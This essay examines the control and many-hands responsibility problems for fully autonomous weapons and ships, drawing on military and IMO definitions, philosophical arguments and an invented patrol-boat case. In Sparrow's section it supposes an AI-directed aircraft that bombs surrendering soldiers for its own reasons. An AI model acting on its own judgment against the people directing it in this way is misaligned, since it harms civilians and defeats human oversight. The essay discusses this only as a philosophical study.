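# The Control Problem and the Many Hands Problem in Fully Autonomous Weapons and Vessels

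## What full autonomy means, and the two problems it raises

An autonomous weapon or vessel carries out tasks such as steering, finding targets or firing without a person directing each step. For decades, navies have laid mines that detect a submarine and launch a torpedo at it. Shipping firms are now developing cargo ships and ferries that they hope will sail themselves. *The Limits of Meaningful Human Control of AI in the Maritime Domain* (Albrecht, Braun and colleagues, 2025) gives the freighter Yara Birkeland and the Zeam ferry as examples.

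Fully autonomous weapons and vessels raise two problems. The control problem is that it is hard to ensure that a system acting on its own does what the people responsible for it intend, and to correct or stop it when it does not. The many hands problem is that when many people contribute to an outcome, it is hard to hold any one of them responsible for it.

### Autonomy by function

Autonomy describes particular functions more than a whole machine. A naval drone boat may keep its course and avoid other ships by itself while an officer ashore picks every target. The functions that matter most for weapons and ships are navigation, target selection and attack.

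The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, takes this approach in its *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026). A maritime autonomous surface ship, or MASS, is a ship that can operate, to some degree, independently of human interaction. Equipment counts as autonomous under the Code if its makers have designed and verified it to determine "control actions" without human intervention under specified conditions. A control action can be gathering information, analysing it, making a decision or carrying it out. Because autonomy is defined for specified conditions, a navigation system might qualify in open water but not in a crowded strait.

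For weapons, the most cited definition comes from Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, which counts a weapon system as autonomous if, after someone has activated it, it can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator" (quoted in DefenseScoop, *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). The Congressional Research Service notes that the directive classifies weapons by the operator's role, with little regard to how sophisticated the technology is. An old and fairly simple device can therefore qualify. The American CAPTOR mine, in use since 1979, is moored in deep water, detects the sound of an approaching submarine and fires a torpedo at it. Sparrow and Lucas (2016), in *When Robots Rule the Waves?*, call it arguably autonomous already, because nobody takes part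 in the decision to launch at the time.

The American definition also covers weapons that an operator supervises and can halt. Full autonomy is narrower. Once activated, a fully autonomous system selects and carries out its critical actions with no human able or expected to intervene. This difference in scope causes confusion. In July 2026, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* said that "autonomous weapons" still had no settled meaning and that people routinely conflated its sub-categories.

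### In, on and out of the loop

Three phrases describe how much control a human has over an autonomous system. A human in the loop must approve each critical action. A human on the loop can override the system but need not approve anything. A human out of the loop can neither approve the system's actions nor override them.

A warship gun that shoots down incoming missiles can operate with people in, on or out of the loop. With a sailor in the loop, the radar picks out a missile, but the gun does not fire until the sailor approves that shot. With a sailor on the loop, the gun fires by itself while the sailor watches, ready to stop it. With people out of the loop, the crew leaves the gun switched on with nobody at the controls.

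Suppose a cargo ship is on a crossing course with a ferry. A remote operator in the loop sees the navigation system propose a turn to starboard and accepts it. An operator on the loop watches the ship begin its turn and can take over the helm. If the satellite link is down, the operator learns only afterwards whether the ship turned.

The phrases describe a system at a given moment, and a lost signal can move a ship from human "on the loop" to human "out of the loop" in a second. Signals are easily lost at sea. Albrecht and colleagues note that bandwidth there is low, and that under water radio hardly works and acoustic signals arrive late. They also use a fourth phrase, human-in-command, for when people decide only when and how to use the system. The machine then makes the individual decisions after deployment, which is close to full autonomy.

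A person in the loop does not necessarily have control. Albrecht and colleagues imagine someone who presses a button every time a light comes on. If each light stands for a grave decision by the machine, the person has formally approved every decision without judging any of them. A person can, however, have control from far away. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computers, yet Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, count that pilot as having meaningful human control. The campaign group Article 36 introduced this term in 2013. It refers to enough human control for the system to respond to human reasons and for its effects to be traceable to a responsible person, though people dispute the exact standard.

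The loop phrases have entered military doctrine too. The US military revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026, according to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The new text foresees a move from humans initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", or from humans in the loop to humans on the loop. It also says that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that Directive 3000.09 does not require this, so if the official is right, it is a matter of practice.

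### The four degrees of ship autonomy

When the IMO began checking its treaties against uncrewed shipping in 2018, it sorted ships into four degrees. In the fuller wording of IMO's *Autonomous shipping*, they are:

- **Degree One:** a ship with automated processes and decision support. Seafarers are on board, and some operations may run unsupervised while the seafarers stand ready to take control.
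- **Degree Two:** a ship that people control from another location, with seafarers on board who can take over.
- **Degree Three:** a ship that people control from another location, with no seafarers on board.
- **Degree Four:** a fully autonomous ship, whose operating system is "able to make decisions and determine actions by itself".

According to PortNews, the IMO said that the numbered degrees were not a hierarchy and that a ship might pass through several in one voyage. The scheme also mixes two questions, because Degrees Two and Three differ in whether anyone is on board, while Degree Four is about who or what decides. *Defining Ship Autonomy by Characteristic Factors* separates these questions by describing a ship in terms of the complexity of its operation, its degree of automation and the presence of operators. It divides operator presence into responsibility on board and responsibility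 in the remote control centre.

The IMO dropped its degrees of autonomy when it adopted the MASS Code. Shipping Australia (2026) explains that a single label misleads because one function can be autonomous while another is under remote control and a third still needs people on board, and this arrangement can change along the route. The Code instead requires an applicant to describe each mode of operation, including which functions are autonomous, which person or software supervises them, and from where.

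The Code is voluntary for now and excludes warships. It also stops short of full autonomy as a normal way to run a ship. Under the Code, a human master should be responsible in every mode and have the means to intervene, and the crew or remote operators should always be ready to take over. If the ship can no longer operate within its approved limits, it should enter a "fallback state" that its designers defined in advance.

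### How a weapon differs from a vessel

A weapon's critical act is an attack, which may take seconds and nobody can undo. A vessel may spend weeks navigating, and its software mostly makes small changes to speed and heading. The danger comes from the number of encounters with other ships, whose crews have to guess what the uncrewed vessel will do next. Seafarers also have a duty to help people lost at sea, including enemies, and Sparrow and Lucas ask what that duty means for a vessel that has no crew to put at risk and may have no way to lift anyone out of the water.

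An armed vessel combines the two. The US Navy tested the Spartan Scout, an inflatable boat capable of remote and semi-autonomous operation, with heavy machine guns as early as 2002 and fired missiles from it in 2012. Sparrow and Lucas think the sea makes some of the targeting easier, because there are fewer people than on land and radar and sonar can distinguish warships from civilian ships fairly well. But merchant ships keep sailing in the same waters during wartime, with no front line separating them from the fighting.

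They also ask whether such a boat is a vessel or a weapon, because the answer affects who has which duties. A vessel must keep a proper lookout and avoid collisions. If the boat is a weapon, the people who deploy it must make sure that its use respects the distinction between combatants and civilians. The legal status of uncrewed ships is a separate dispute.

### The people behind the system

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* covers design, development, acquisition, testing, fielding and employment. For employment alone, a Department of Defense release lists three kinds of people: those who authorise the use of a weapon, those who direct its use and those who operate it. The table shows who is typically involved with a weapon or an armed vessel.

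| Person | What they decide | What they usually know |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | Sensors, software, built-in limits, behaviour when the link fails | How the system works and where it is weak; little about where it will go |
| Supplier | What to build, document, sell and update | Defects that customers report; much that it may keep as a trade secret |
| Tester | Which conditions to try and what counts as a pass | Performance in those conditions and no others |
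| Procurement official | What to buy and to which requirements | The contract and a summary of the tests |
| Legal reviewer | Whether the weapon may enter service, and with what restrictions | The law, and the intended use as others describe it |
| Commander | Whether, where and under what rules to use it | The mission and the civilians nearby; little about the software |
| Operator or remote master | Whether to launch, override or recall it while the link works | What the screen shows |

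Each row may stand for a whole team, and civilian ships involve more parties. A government authority certifies the ship. The remote operations centre, where people ashore monitor or control the ship, may belong to a different company from the one that manages it. The remote operator who works the controls need not be the master, who is responsible for the whole ship.

### When a person deserves blame

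Philosophers and lawyers usually blame someone for a harm only if the person meets two conditions. The control condition is that the person could have affected the outcome, which a driver cannot do when well-kept brakes fail without warning. The knowledge condition is that the person knew or should have known what was at stake. A nurse who injects the wrong drug because the factory mislabelled the vial does not meet it.

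Both conditions can be met before the harm occurs. The driver who skipped every service had control in the months when a garage could have found the fault, and should have known the risk. The philosopher Miller (2025) applies this reasoning to weapons. He holds politicians and commanders morally responsible for the unjust harm that results if they deploy a weapon they know, or should know, is unpredictable. Designers, manufacturers and operators who have the same information share that responsibility. It is harder to settle how specific the foresight has to be, since someone can know that a weapon will make some mistakes without knowing that it will mistake one particular kind of boat for another.

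Being to blame is also different from causing harm. A volcano can cause deaths, and Miller notes that a robot can too, but neither can be blamed for them. Nor is being to blame the same as owing compensation, since a shipowner may have to pay for damage that was nobody's fault.

### The two problems

The control problem arises because the people accountable for the system decide in advance where it operates, what it may target, how long it runs and what it does if contact fails. It then meets situations they did not foresee, and may respond in ways they would have forbidden. To correct it, they must notice the error, understand it and get a command through in time, but under full autonomy they cannot get the command through in time. Miller thinks systems that keep learning in use are harder to predict, but he treats control as a matter of degree, which people can partly recover by switching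 off learning during a mission or by limiting the weapon's range and firepower. Horowitz and Scharre worry that a single failure could lead an autonomous weapon to attack many wrong targets. Researchers on advanced AI use "control problem" for the broader problem of keeping very capable AI systems under human direction. The narrower problem discussed here does not require a highly intelligent machine, and even a mine with an acoustic sensor can raise it.

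The many hands problem arises when an organisation divides work so finely that each person contributes a small and perhaps reasonable part, but nobody has enough control over the result, or enough knowledge of it, to be fairly blamed. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem in 1980 with public officials in mind, and it can occur without machines. In the weapons version that Horowitz and Scharre describe, people developed, tested, manufactured and deployed a weapon that malfunctioned and struck the wrong target, which the operator never chose. It may be true that "the navy" did it, but that does not settle which person to hold responsible. If blame still seems due and no person meets the conditions for it, philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

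Either problem can occur without the other. An inventor who builds and releases an armed robot alone creates a control problem, but only one person is responsible. The many hands problem can arise without any autonomous system, as when a fully crewed ferry sinks because of small lapses by the shipyard, the inspector and the owner.

### An invented case: the patrol boat

Suppose that a navy at war sends an armed uncrewed boat to guard the approach to a harbour. The boat navigates by itself. While the link works, an operator ashore must approve each attack. If the link fails, the boat may fire on any craft that enters its zone, closes at speed and broadcasts no identification. (The 2012 text of Directive 3000.09, in the Department of Defense's section on semi-autonomous weapons, required designers of uncrewed platforms to prevent attacks on targets that no operator had already selected when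 communications failed. The invented navy has no such rule.)

On the second evening, jamming cuts the link. Forty minutes later, a wooden fishing vessel with a broken transponder turns towards the boat to recover a net. The boat's software classifies the vessel as an attack craft, and the boat opens fire and kills two of the fishing crew. Every component has worked as specified, and nobody intended to attack a fishing vessel.

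The designer knew that the software had trouble with small wooden hulls and said so in a technical annex, but the supplier's summary left the annex out. The tester ran the trials by day, against steel and fibreglass boats, and recorded a pass. The procurement official bought the boat based on that pass, and the legal reviewer approved it for waters "substantially free of civilian traffic". The commander had closed the zone to shipping and knew that a few fishermen ignored the order, but had never heard of the trouble with wooden hulls. The operator, who was watching four boats that evening, saw the link drop and pressed recall, but the signal never arrived.

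## The control problem: whether anyone controls a system that acts unsupervised

When the patrol boat opened fire, nobody could call it back, and it seems that nobody was in control. Philosophers have argued for two decades over whether anyone controls machines that act unsupervised, and what it would mean for blame if nobody does.

### Machines that learn

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) began the debate with a discussion of "learning automata", or machines that change their own rules of behaviour through experience. Matthias starts from how people ordinarily assign responsibility for a machine. The operator is responsible for what happens if the machine works as the manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it does not. For example, someone who burns down a house with a candle is to blame, but if the candle explodes, its maker is. Responsibility passes to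 the operator with the operating manual, which describes what the machine will do and so gives the operator control of it.

Machines that learn upset this arrangement. Suppose a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle through a sandstorm on Mars. Radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Matthias thinks nobody would blame the technician, and society would bear the loss. Now suppose the vehicle steers itself. Each time it crosses a stretch of ground, it stores an image and an estimate of how hard the crossing was, and it uses these records to judge the ground ahead. It falls into a hole again, but this time the technician gave no command. The programmer can say that the method was sensible, the code was correct, and the vehicle acted on data it had collected after landing.

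Matthias describes how programmers gradually lose control as their methods change. A programmer who writes ordinary code can inspect and correct every instruction. An expert system, which draws conclusions from stored facts and rules, may combine them in an order that nobody planned, but people can still read the rules. A neural network stores what it has learned in a large matrix of numbers that nobody can read directly, so people can check it only by trying inputs and watching the outputs. A system that also learns by trial and error while in use keeps changing after it has been tested, and some errors are unavoidable because it learns from them. Finally, a machine that moves around out of its maker's sight may go wrong long before anyone finds out. One of his examples is the targeting system of a military missile.

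He concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or accept a responsibility gap.

Nobody could predict the particular error in these examples, but the maker may know that errors of that kind will happen. Matthias accepts in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning lift without properly advertising its dangers, but he treats this as a different point. He also says that statistics cannot settle responsibility, because knowing that 97% of lifts perform almost perfectly is no guarantee against an error. That is true, but blame does not usually depend on guarantees. If an airline knows that one in a hundred of its engines has a dangerous crack and flies them all, it is to blame when one fails and the aircraft crashes, even though it could not have predicted which aircraft that would be.

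A weapon also does not have to learn at sea. A navy can train the software, freeze it so that it stops changing, and then test it, though its inner workings remain hard to interpret. The patrol boat's designer had found and recorded the problem with wooden hulls, so at least one person could predict that kind of error.

### Sparrow's three suspects

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, turned the worry about control into an argument against using autonomous weapons at all. He imagines an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated AI, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are plainly trying to surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned. The system had full knowledge of the situation and had its reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much, or that it wanted revenge for other robots. A human who did this would face a charge of war crimes. Sparrow asks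 whom to put on trial, and his argument runs as follows:

1. People can fight a war justly only if they can fairly hold someone responsible for the deaths in it.
2. They cannot fairly blame the programmers for what a truly autonomous weapon does.
3. They cannot fairly blame the commander who sent it.
4. They cannot blame the machine.
5. It is therefore unjust to use such weapons in war.

The demand for a responsible person rests partly on respect for the enemy. Sparrow thinks that killing people without anyone answering for the decision treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. The demand also has a practical basis, since courts cannot prosecute war crimes if nobody can identify the criminals. He allows for accidents in which nobody is to blame, but considers a weapon unjust if its nature makes it *typically* impossible to hold anyone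 responsible. This is hard to show, because a type of weapon that kills the wrong people mostly through somebody's carelessness passes the test, however bad it may be in other ways.

#### The programmers

Sparrow sets negligence aside, since careless programmers are plainly to blame. He gives careful programmers two defences. First, if the makers have told the buyer that the weapon may attack the wrong targets, the buyer takes on the risk. Second, the more autonomous the weapon is, the more it can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. He compares blaming them for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

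The first defence works only if the warning reaches the people who decide. The patrol boat's supplier left it out of the summary, so the buyer never knowingly accepted the risk. The comparison with parents is weaker because manufacturers, unlike parents, choose the sensors, run trials before release and build in limits on what the system can do, and people can judge whether they did these things well.

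#### The commander

Sparrow accepts that if a weapon's autonomy means only that people cannot always predict what it will do, the officer who orders its use is responsible for the deaths it causes. The same is true of an officer who fires long-range artillery knowing that shells may land off target. But Sparrow thinks autonomy must mean more than that, because people advertise these weapons as smarter and more accurate than ordinary ones. Unlike ordinary weapons, they choose their own targets. The officer's orders influence those choices but do not determine them, and at some point it becomes unfair to punish the officer for what the machine chooses.

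Much therefore depends on what "choose" means. Sparrow has in mind future machines with something like beliefs, desires and values, which they revise through experience. He admits that the sense in which such a machine *could* attack the wrong target is somewhat mysterious, and he leaves out free will as too large a topic. The patrol boat is not such a machine. People gave it a zone and rules about speed and identification, and it fired on a vessel that met them. On Sparrow's terms, it is the same kind of weapon as artillery, so its commander can be to blame.

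Schieman takes the objection further in *The Soldier's Share*. He argues that if people were responsible only for acts that served their own ends, no soldier would ever have acted autonomously, because soldiers fight for the ends of a political community. In his view, responsibility in war has always been shared between those who kill and those who direct them. His main example is Steven Green, an American soldier in Iraq who, with others from his platoon, left his post and took part in the rape and murder of a fourteen-year-old girl and the killing of her family. Green had earlier told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill. Schieman holds that Green is fully guilty and that Green's superiors were also to blame for leaving him on duty.

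The example supports blaming commanders who ignore signs that someone or something is unfit to kill. Its implications for the patrol boat's commander are less clear, because the sign never reached him. Schieman expects sophisticated weapons to make the duties of foresight and competence more demanding. If so, the commander should arguably have asked, before letting the software fire unsupervised, what it was bad at recognising.

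#### The machine

Sparrow argues that people can hold a machine responsible only if they can punish it. They could switch it off, damage it or withhold any pay it received, but none of this would count as punishment unless the machine suffered in a way that moved people as human suffering does. Such a machine would be a moral person, and its destruction in battle would matter as much as a soldier's death, which would defeat the purpose of sending machines.

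Miller also concludes that a machine cannot be blamed, but his argument does not rely on the claim that blame requires the possibility of suffering, which not everyone will accept. He argues that a machine can follow a rule that stands in for a moral principle, such as firing only at people who carry weapons and wear a certain uniform, but cannot recognise a moral reason as such. Few of Sparrow's critics have tried to defend autonomous weapons by arguing that the weapon itself can be held responsible.

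#### Child soldiers

Sparrow argues that a machine can be autonomous enough to relieve its commander of blame without being autonomous enough to deserve blame itself. He compares such machines to child soldiers, who make real decisions, so the adults who send them do not fully control them, but who understand too little to be punished fairly. He thinks intelligent weapons will remain in this position for the foreseeable future. Using them is therefore unfair either to the people they kill, if nobody answers for the deaths, or to the commander, if he answers for something beyond his control.

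But few people would excuse a commander who armed children. They would blame him for giving decisions about killing to those who could not answer for them, whatever any particular child went on to do. That judgement concerns a choice he made while he still had control.

### Pressing the start button

Calderonio (2025), in *The Start Button Problem*, bases a defence of human responsibility on that earlier moment. He imagines a fully automated car factory in which a person only presses a button to start each production cycle. The robots normally build the car as planned, but one day a part is missing. They make a substitute from other parts and produce a working car that differs from the design.

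Calderonio argues that even then the robots have not decided anything, but have executed a program that allowed for adaptation from the beginning. A person can stay in bed when the alarm clock rings, but the factory cannot refuse to start. It also cannot start until someone presses the button and says what it should make. He makes the same objection to the comparison with children, who grow up and leave their parents' care, whereas an AI system needs somebody to activate it however capable it becomes.

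He then applies the argument to Sparrow's commander. The commander could choose whether to activate the weapon, so he meets the control condition. The weapon's errors depended on his decision to activate it, and they were foreseeable because he knew that it would operate by itself and could make mistakes.

This is a good reply to the claim that the commander had no control, but it does not show that he is to blame for every death that follows. A driver chooses to start the car and knows that brakes can fail, but these facts do not by themselves make him to blame for a crash when well-kept brakes fail. Blame also depends on how likely the mistake was, how bad it would be and what the person did to prevent it. Calderonio partly concedes this when he says that it "may be too much" to put the whole outcome on the person who started the factory when the robots do something unforeseeable. He says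 his argument narrows the responsibility gap even if it does not entirely close it.

The patrol boat's commander is in a worse position than the driver. He knew that a few fishermen ignored the closure, and he sent out a boat that would fire without approval if the link failed. Even without knowing about wooden hulls, he could have foreseen that the boat might meet a fisherman while nobody could stop it. If he is to blame, it is for taking that risk.

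Calderonio's argument is less relevant to the control problem itself. The commander may be responsible for a boat that he can no longer direct or stop after pressing the button, and showing that he is responsible for the deaths does not prevent them.

### Control by degrees

Miller treats control as a matter of degree, so he asks whether the control that remains is morally acceptable. He considers the weapon's firepower, its range, whether it learns during a mission, the quality of the sensor data, how close civilians are and what is at stake in the war. People have a good deal of control over a small drone that flies a few kilometres to a trench line long after civilians have left, even if no one can say exactly which soldier it will hit. They would not have that much control if the same drone flew over a market town.

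Miller also argues that not knowing what a weapon will do can be a reason to blame the people who use it. When even the designers do not understand how a system reaches its results, commanders cannot know whether it will comply with the rule against targeting civilians. Miller thinks they should then follow the precautionary principle, under which people should hold back when they know too little about a possibly serious harm. If they are aware of how little they know and go ahead anyway, he holds them responsible for what results.

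Miller still wants to prohibit weapons that no human can override. He finds it very hard to see why anyone would design one, since the same weapon with an override would do the same job. He accepts some weapons that attack by themselves if they have an override, and he describes three cases. In the easiest, people have enough time and information to judge every attack and stop it. In a harder case, so many enemy aircraft arrive at once that nobody can judge each one, but an officer can decide whether to let the weapon start and can halt it at any point. In the hardest, a single attacker has civilians close by, and an officer could physically press the override but has no time to make an informed decision. Miller thinks deployment might be justified even then, if the attacker would otherwise kill a very large number of civilians.

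In the hardest case the override adds very little, because the officer has no better basis for using it than for leaving it alone. Responsibility rests on the earlier decision to deploy the weapon, as it would if the weapon had no override. Miller can answer that an override remains useful if the weapon malfunctions. That is a good reason to include one, but it doesn't show that everyone who has an override has control.

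His rule also has problems when signals fail. Jamming put the patrol boat beyond recall, though nobody had designed it to be, and the rules people had given it for that situation allowed it to keep firing. A ban on weapons without an override would have had to cover those rules as well as the boat's normal operation.

### Control gaps

Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp, in *The Risks of Autonomous Machines* (2023), argue that philosophers have focused on the wrong gap, because autonomous machines do not create responsibility gaps. In their view, some of the harm is blameless, so nobody who should be held responsible for it is missing. Where blame is due, it is indirect and falls on people such as the designers, manufacturers or regulators who allowed a dangerous machine to be used.

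The real defect, in their view, is a *control gap*. They borrow the idea of guidance control from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, whose account of control also influenced Matthias. Roughly, people have guidance control when they act from their own way of making decisions and it responds to reasons. A driver who would brake if a child ran into the road has it. A machine has only causal control, meaning that it can bring things about but does not understand reasons. It can still be built to behave much as a person with guidance control would, so that its risk is morally acceptable. If it falls short of that standard, there is a control gap.

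On this account, the patrol boat already had a control gap when it left harbour, because it could not distinguish a vessel recovering a net from one making an attack, and a competent sailor on watch often could. The gap would have existed even if no fisherman had ever come near. An inspector could have found it before any accident by testing the boat against wooden vessels at dusk, without having to decide whom to blame.

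The proposal deals better with the control problem than with Sparrow's concern for the dead. Suppose a navy tests its boats thoroughly, reduces the risk to an acceptable level and still kills two fishermen. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp can call those deaths blameless. The families may reply that someone chose to let a machine decide whom to shoot, and that a low error rate does not answer their objection. Whether they are right depends on whether a person must make each decision to kill in war, or only the decision to accept the risk.

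### Tracking and tracing

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offered a more detailed standard in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), which also builds on Fischer and Ravizza. They set two conditions for meaningful human control:

- **Tracking:** the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings.
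- **Tracing:** it must be possible to trace what the system does to at least one person involved in its design or operation who understands what it can do, and who understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

A system tracks reasons if its behaviour would change when those reasons change. A thermostat tracks a very simple reason, since it turns the heating off once the room is warm enough. Tracing resembles the way people judge a drunk driver. The driver may be unable to steer at the moment of the crash, but people blame them for the earlier decision to drink before driving.

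The patrol boat fails the tracking condition. The navy had a strong reason not to kill fishermen, and the wooden hull, the net in the water and the turn towards that net were all visible signs of fishing. None of these affected whether the patrol boat fired. It responded to position, speed and missing identification, a combination that usually accompanies an attack but had a different cause that evening. In waters where only warships sail, the same software might track the navy's reasons quite well. Whether a weapon meets the condition therefore depends on where it is used, and laboratory tests cannot show that it will meet the condition everywhere.

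It is harder to judge whether the tracing condition is met. The designer knew about the software's weakness and the commander knew about the fishermen, but neither knew both. The condition therefore fails if it requires one person who actually understood what the boat might do in that harbour. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also count a person who was in a position to understand, and the commander could have asked for the technical annex. Whether that is enough depends on whether a reasonable commander would have known to ask, so applying the condition reopens the old dispute over what people should have known.

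The two conditions show two repairs a navy could make, though neither would put a person back in charge of each shot. The navy could program the boat to hold fire when the link fails, or to warn an unidentified craft and keep its distance, which would bring the boat's behaviour closer to the navy's reasons. It could also refuse to deploy the boat until the commander had been briefed on the software's errors.

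The word "relevant" is difficult to apply because a commander may have reasons that the law forbids. A weapon that tracked those reasons faithfully would be under his control in one sense but dangerous to everyone else. Someone has to decide whose reasons count before anyone can test whether the weapon responds to them.

### Whether control can survive the highest autonomy

Albrecht and colleagues think meaningful human control is the only answer to responsibility gaps that anyone has developed so far, and that it cannot work for highly autonomous systems. They understand such control more strictly than Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do. They do not think it is enough for a human operator to decide when and how to use the system. The operator must also be significantly involved in every ethically weighty decision the system makes, and have the expertise to assess each one.

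They derive a dilemma from this. People build highly autonomous systems to gain speed, accuracy or safety, and to hand over tasks that humans would otherwise do. If an expert has to assess every important decision, the system loses much of that advantage. If the expert approves decisions quickly to avoid delays, the control becomes a formality. Even a qualified person with time to think may defer too readily to the machine (automation bias), and a poor connection at sea may prevent any human involvement. Albrecht and colleagues describe restoring human control as coming full circle, because people remove the human to gain the benefits of autonomy and then bring the human back to deal with the problems this causes.

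Matthias had noticed the same difficulty in 2004. One of his examples is a machine that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no senior pathologist. An expert could check each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but if an expert were available, nobody would need the machine. Sparrow thought that requiring a human to approve each attack would avoid his dilemma in the short to medium term. But he expected military competition to add to the pressure to drop that requirement, because combat is getting faster and enemies will attack the communication links. A country whose weapons can attack without approval would therefore have an advantage over one whose weapons need it.

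Albrecht and colleagues conclude that if weapons must never create responsibility gaps, then fully autonomous weapons are unjustified, and armed forces should at most use AI to support human decisions or to take over tasks that are not ethically critical. But if the makers of a civilian ship can clearly demonstrate that it is safe enough, Albrecht and colleagues find it difficult to say what ethical barrier would remain. Testing and stricter governance could then replace direct human control.

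The distinction is plausible, even though autonomous ships can cause responsibility gaps too. Albrecht and colleagues cite the Uber car that ran over a pedestrian while in autonomous mode as a standard example of such a gap, and a ferry that ran over a swimmer would raise the same questions. They must therefore consider a gap tolerable when the risk is low and harm is never the purpose. A weapon's purpose is to destroy its target, often with people inside, so even a perfectly accurate weapon leaves open who decided that those people should die. This suggests that evidence of safe navigation could justify letting an armed vessel steer, but not fire, without supervision.

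The general claim of incompatibility is less secure, because it follows from the requirement that a human take part in each weighty decision. That requirement already rules out control over a system that decides for itself. Tracking and tracing require only that the system respond to the right reasons and that some informed person be answerable for it. An unsupervised system can meet both conditions.

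A navy might lay a CAPTOR mine where only enemy submarines travel, on the orders of an officer who has studied the test results and knows what the sensor cannot tell apart. Nobody has meaningful control over the mine by the standard of Albrecht and colleagues, since no human is involved when it fires. The officer may well have meaningful control by the standard of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, but would lose it if a neutral submarine began using the same route, even though nothing in the mine had changed.

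## The many hands problem: whether responsibility survives being divided

An officer who studies a mine's test results before laying it has both the authority to use the mine and the knowledge to judge it. In a large navy, the authority and the knowledge often belong to different people. The patrol boat's designer had the knowledge, and its commander had the authority. An organisation can divide its work this way until nobody has enough of both to be blamed.

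### From government offices to software

Dennis Thompson argued in 1980 that when many officials help to make a government policy, they should be judged one at a time, by asking whether each contributed to the outcome and whether ignorance or compulsion excused them. He rejected the common practice of blaming whoever is at the top, because it can hold a minister responsible for something she could neither have known nor prevented. He also rejected the other common answer, blaming the whole organisation, because it would include a clerk who objected along with the colleagues who ignored her.

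The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computing in 1996. One of her cases was the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that killed and injured patients. She described four barriers to accountability, which she and others revisited for machine learning in a paper by Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022):

- **Many hands:** Thompson's problem, now among the people who make and use computer systems.
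- **Bugs:** developers say that all software contains errors, and treat each error as nobody's fault.
- **The computer as scapegoat:** people blame the machine as if it were a moral agent.
- **Ownership without liability:** companies own and sell software but refuse to answer for the harm it does.

An inquiry into the patrol boat could encounter all four. For example, the supplier might say that every image classifier makes mistakes. That is true, but it is a weaker excuse for an error that the designer had already described in an annex.

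Nissenbaum was concerned with accountability, meaning having to answer for what happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that people often confuse responsibility with liability, and that looking only at who must pay leaves out much of what matters. The navy could compensate the fishermen's families in full without anyone explaining why the boat fired.

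### When the group is responsible and no member is

In 2012, Ibo van de Poel and colleagues gave a stricter definition, under which a many hands problem exists when it is reasonable to hold a group responsible for an outcome but not to hold any of its members responsible. Knowing exactly who did what would not solve such a problem.

The definition requires a group that can be responsible in its own right, which not every collection of people can be. *What in the World Is Collective Responsibility?* considers a random collection of people who fail to act together. Each may be responsible for failing to contribute, but they are too loosely connected to form a group that could itself be blamed. A navy is different because it has procedures, a budget and officers who can change its orders. The people behind the patrol boat fall in between, since some work for the navy and some for a supplier.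 If any group is responsible for the deaths, the navy is the best candidate, because it could have demanded the annex and made sure the commander read it.

People use "many hands" for three different situations.

Sometimes nobody is at fault because everyone did their part with reasonable care, but the parts combined badly. In *The many-hands and many-causes problems*, Reinhart uses "many causes" for a related case, in which a large and complicated project does harm through a combination of factors that nobody anticipated. The group may still be responsible if it could have found the dangerous combination by having its members share what they knew. Otherwise, the harm looks more like an accident.

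Sometimes people are at fault for a harm, but each person's fault seems too small to match it. *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva, 2024) takes an example from the philosopher Philip Pettit. In March 1987 a ferry sank in the English Channel and nearly two hundred people drowned. The official inquiry found that the company's checking and management routines were very poor. But the courts penalised nobody in a way that might seem appropriate, because they could not identify an individual who was seriously enough at fault.

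A case in *Being implicated* shows that the difficulty can remain even when each person is clearly at fault. An earthquake traps a man under a beam. Three passers-by, unaware of one another, hear him calling but walk on because the site is dirty and the weather is bad. Any two of them could have lifted the beam, but one could not, and the man dies. All three deserve indignation, yet each can truthfully say that stopping alone would not have saved him.

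Sometimes one person was seriously at fault, but nobody can find out who, perhaps because the records are missing or the supplier treats them as trade secrets. This is not a many hands problem by van de Poel's definition, since a member of the group is responsible. It is the easiest of the three cases to remedy, because better records could identify the person. They would not help with the ferry company if they only showed in more detail how small each lapse was.

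### The patrol boat, person by person

The table lists what each person knew and could have changed before the boat killed the fishermen, assuming that the tester and the procurement official saw only the supplier's summary.

| Person | Could have changed | Knew | Did not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | The software, and what it could do without a link | It misread small wooden hulls | Fishermen were using the closed zone |
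| Supplier | What the summary contained | The annex existed | Where the navy would send the boat |
| Tester | The time of day and the types of hull in the trials | The trials used steel and fibreglass boats in daylight | Wooden hulls were a weakness |
| Procurement official | Whether to buy, and which documents to demand | The boat had passed | The supplier had left out a warning |
| Legal reviewer | Whether to approve the boat, and for which waters | The law and the intended use | Fishermen would ignore the closure |
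| Commander | Whether to send the boat, and under which rules | A few fishermen ignored the closure; the boat could fire without a link | Wooden hulls were a weakness |
| Operator | Whether to recall the boat while the link worked | The link had dropped | What the boat was about to do |

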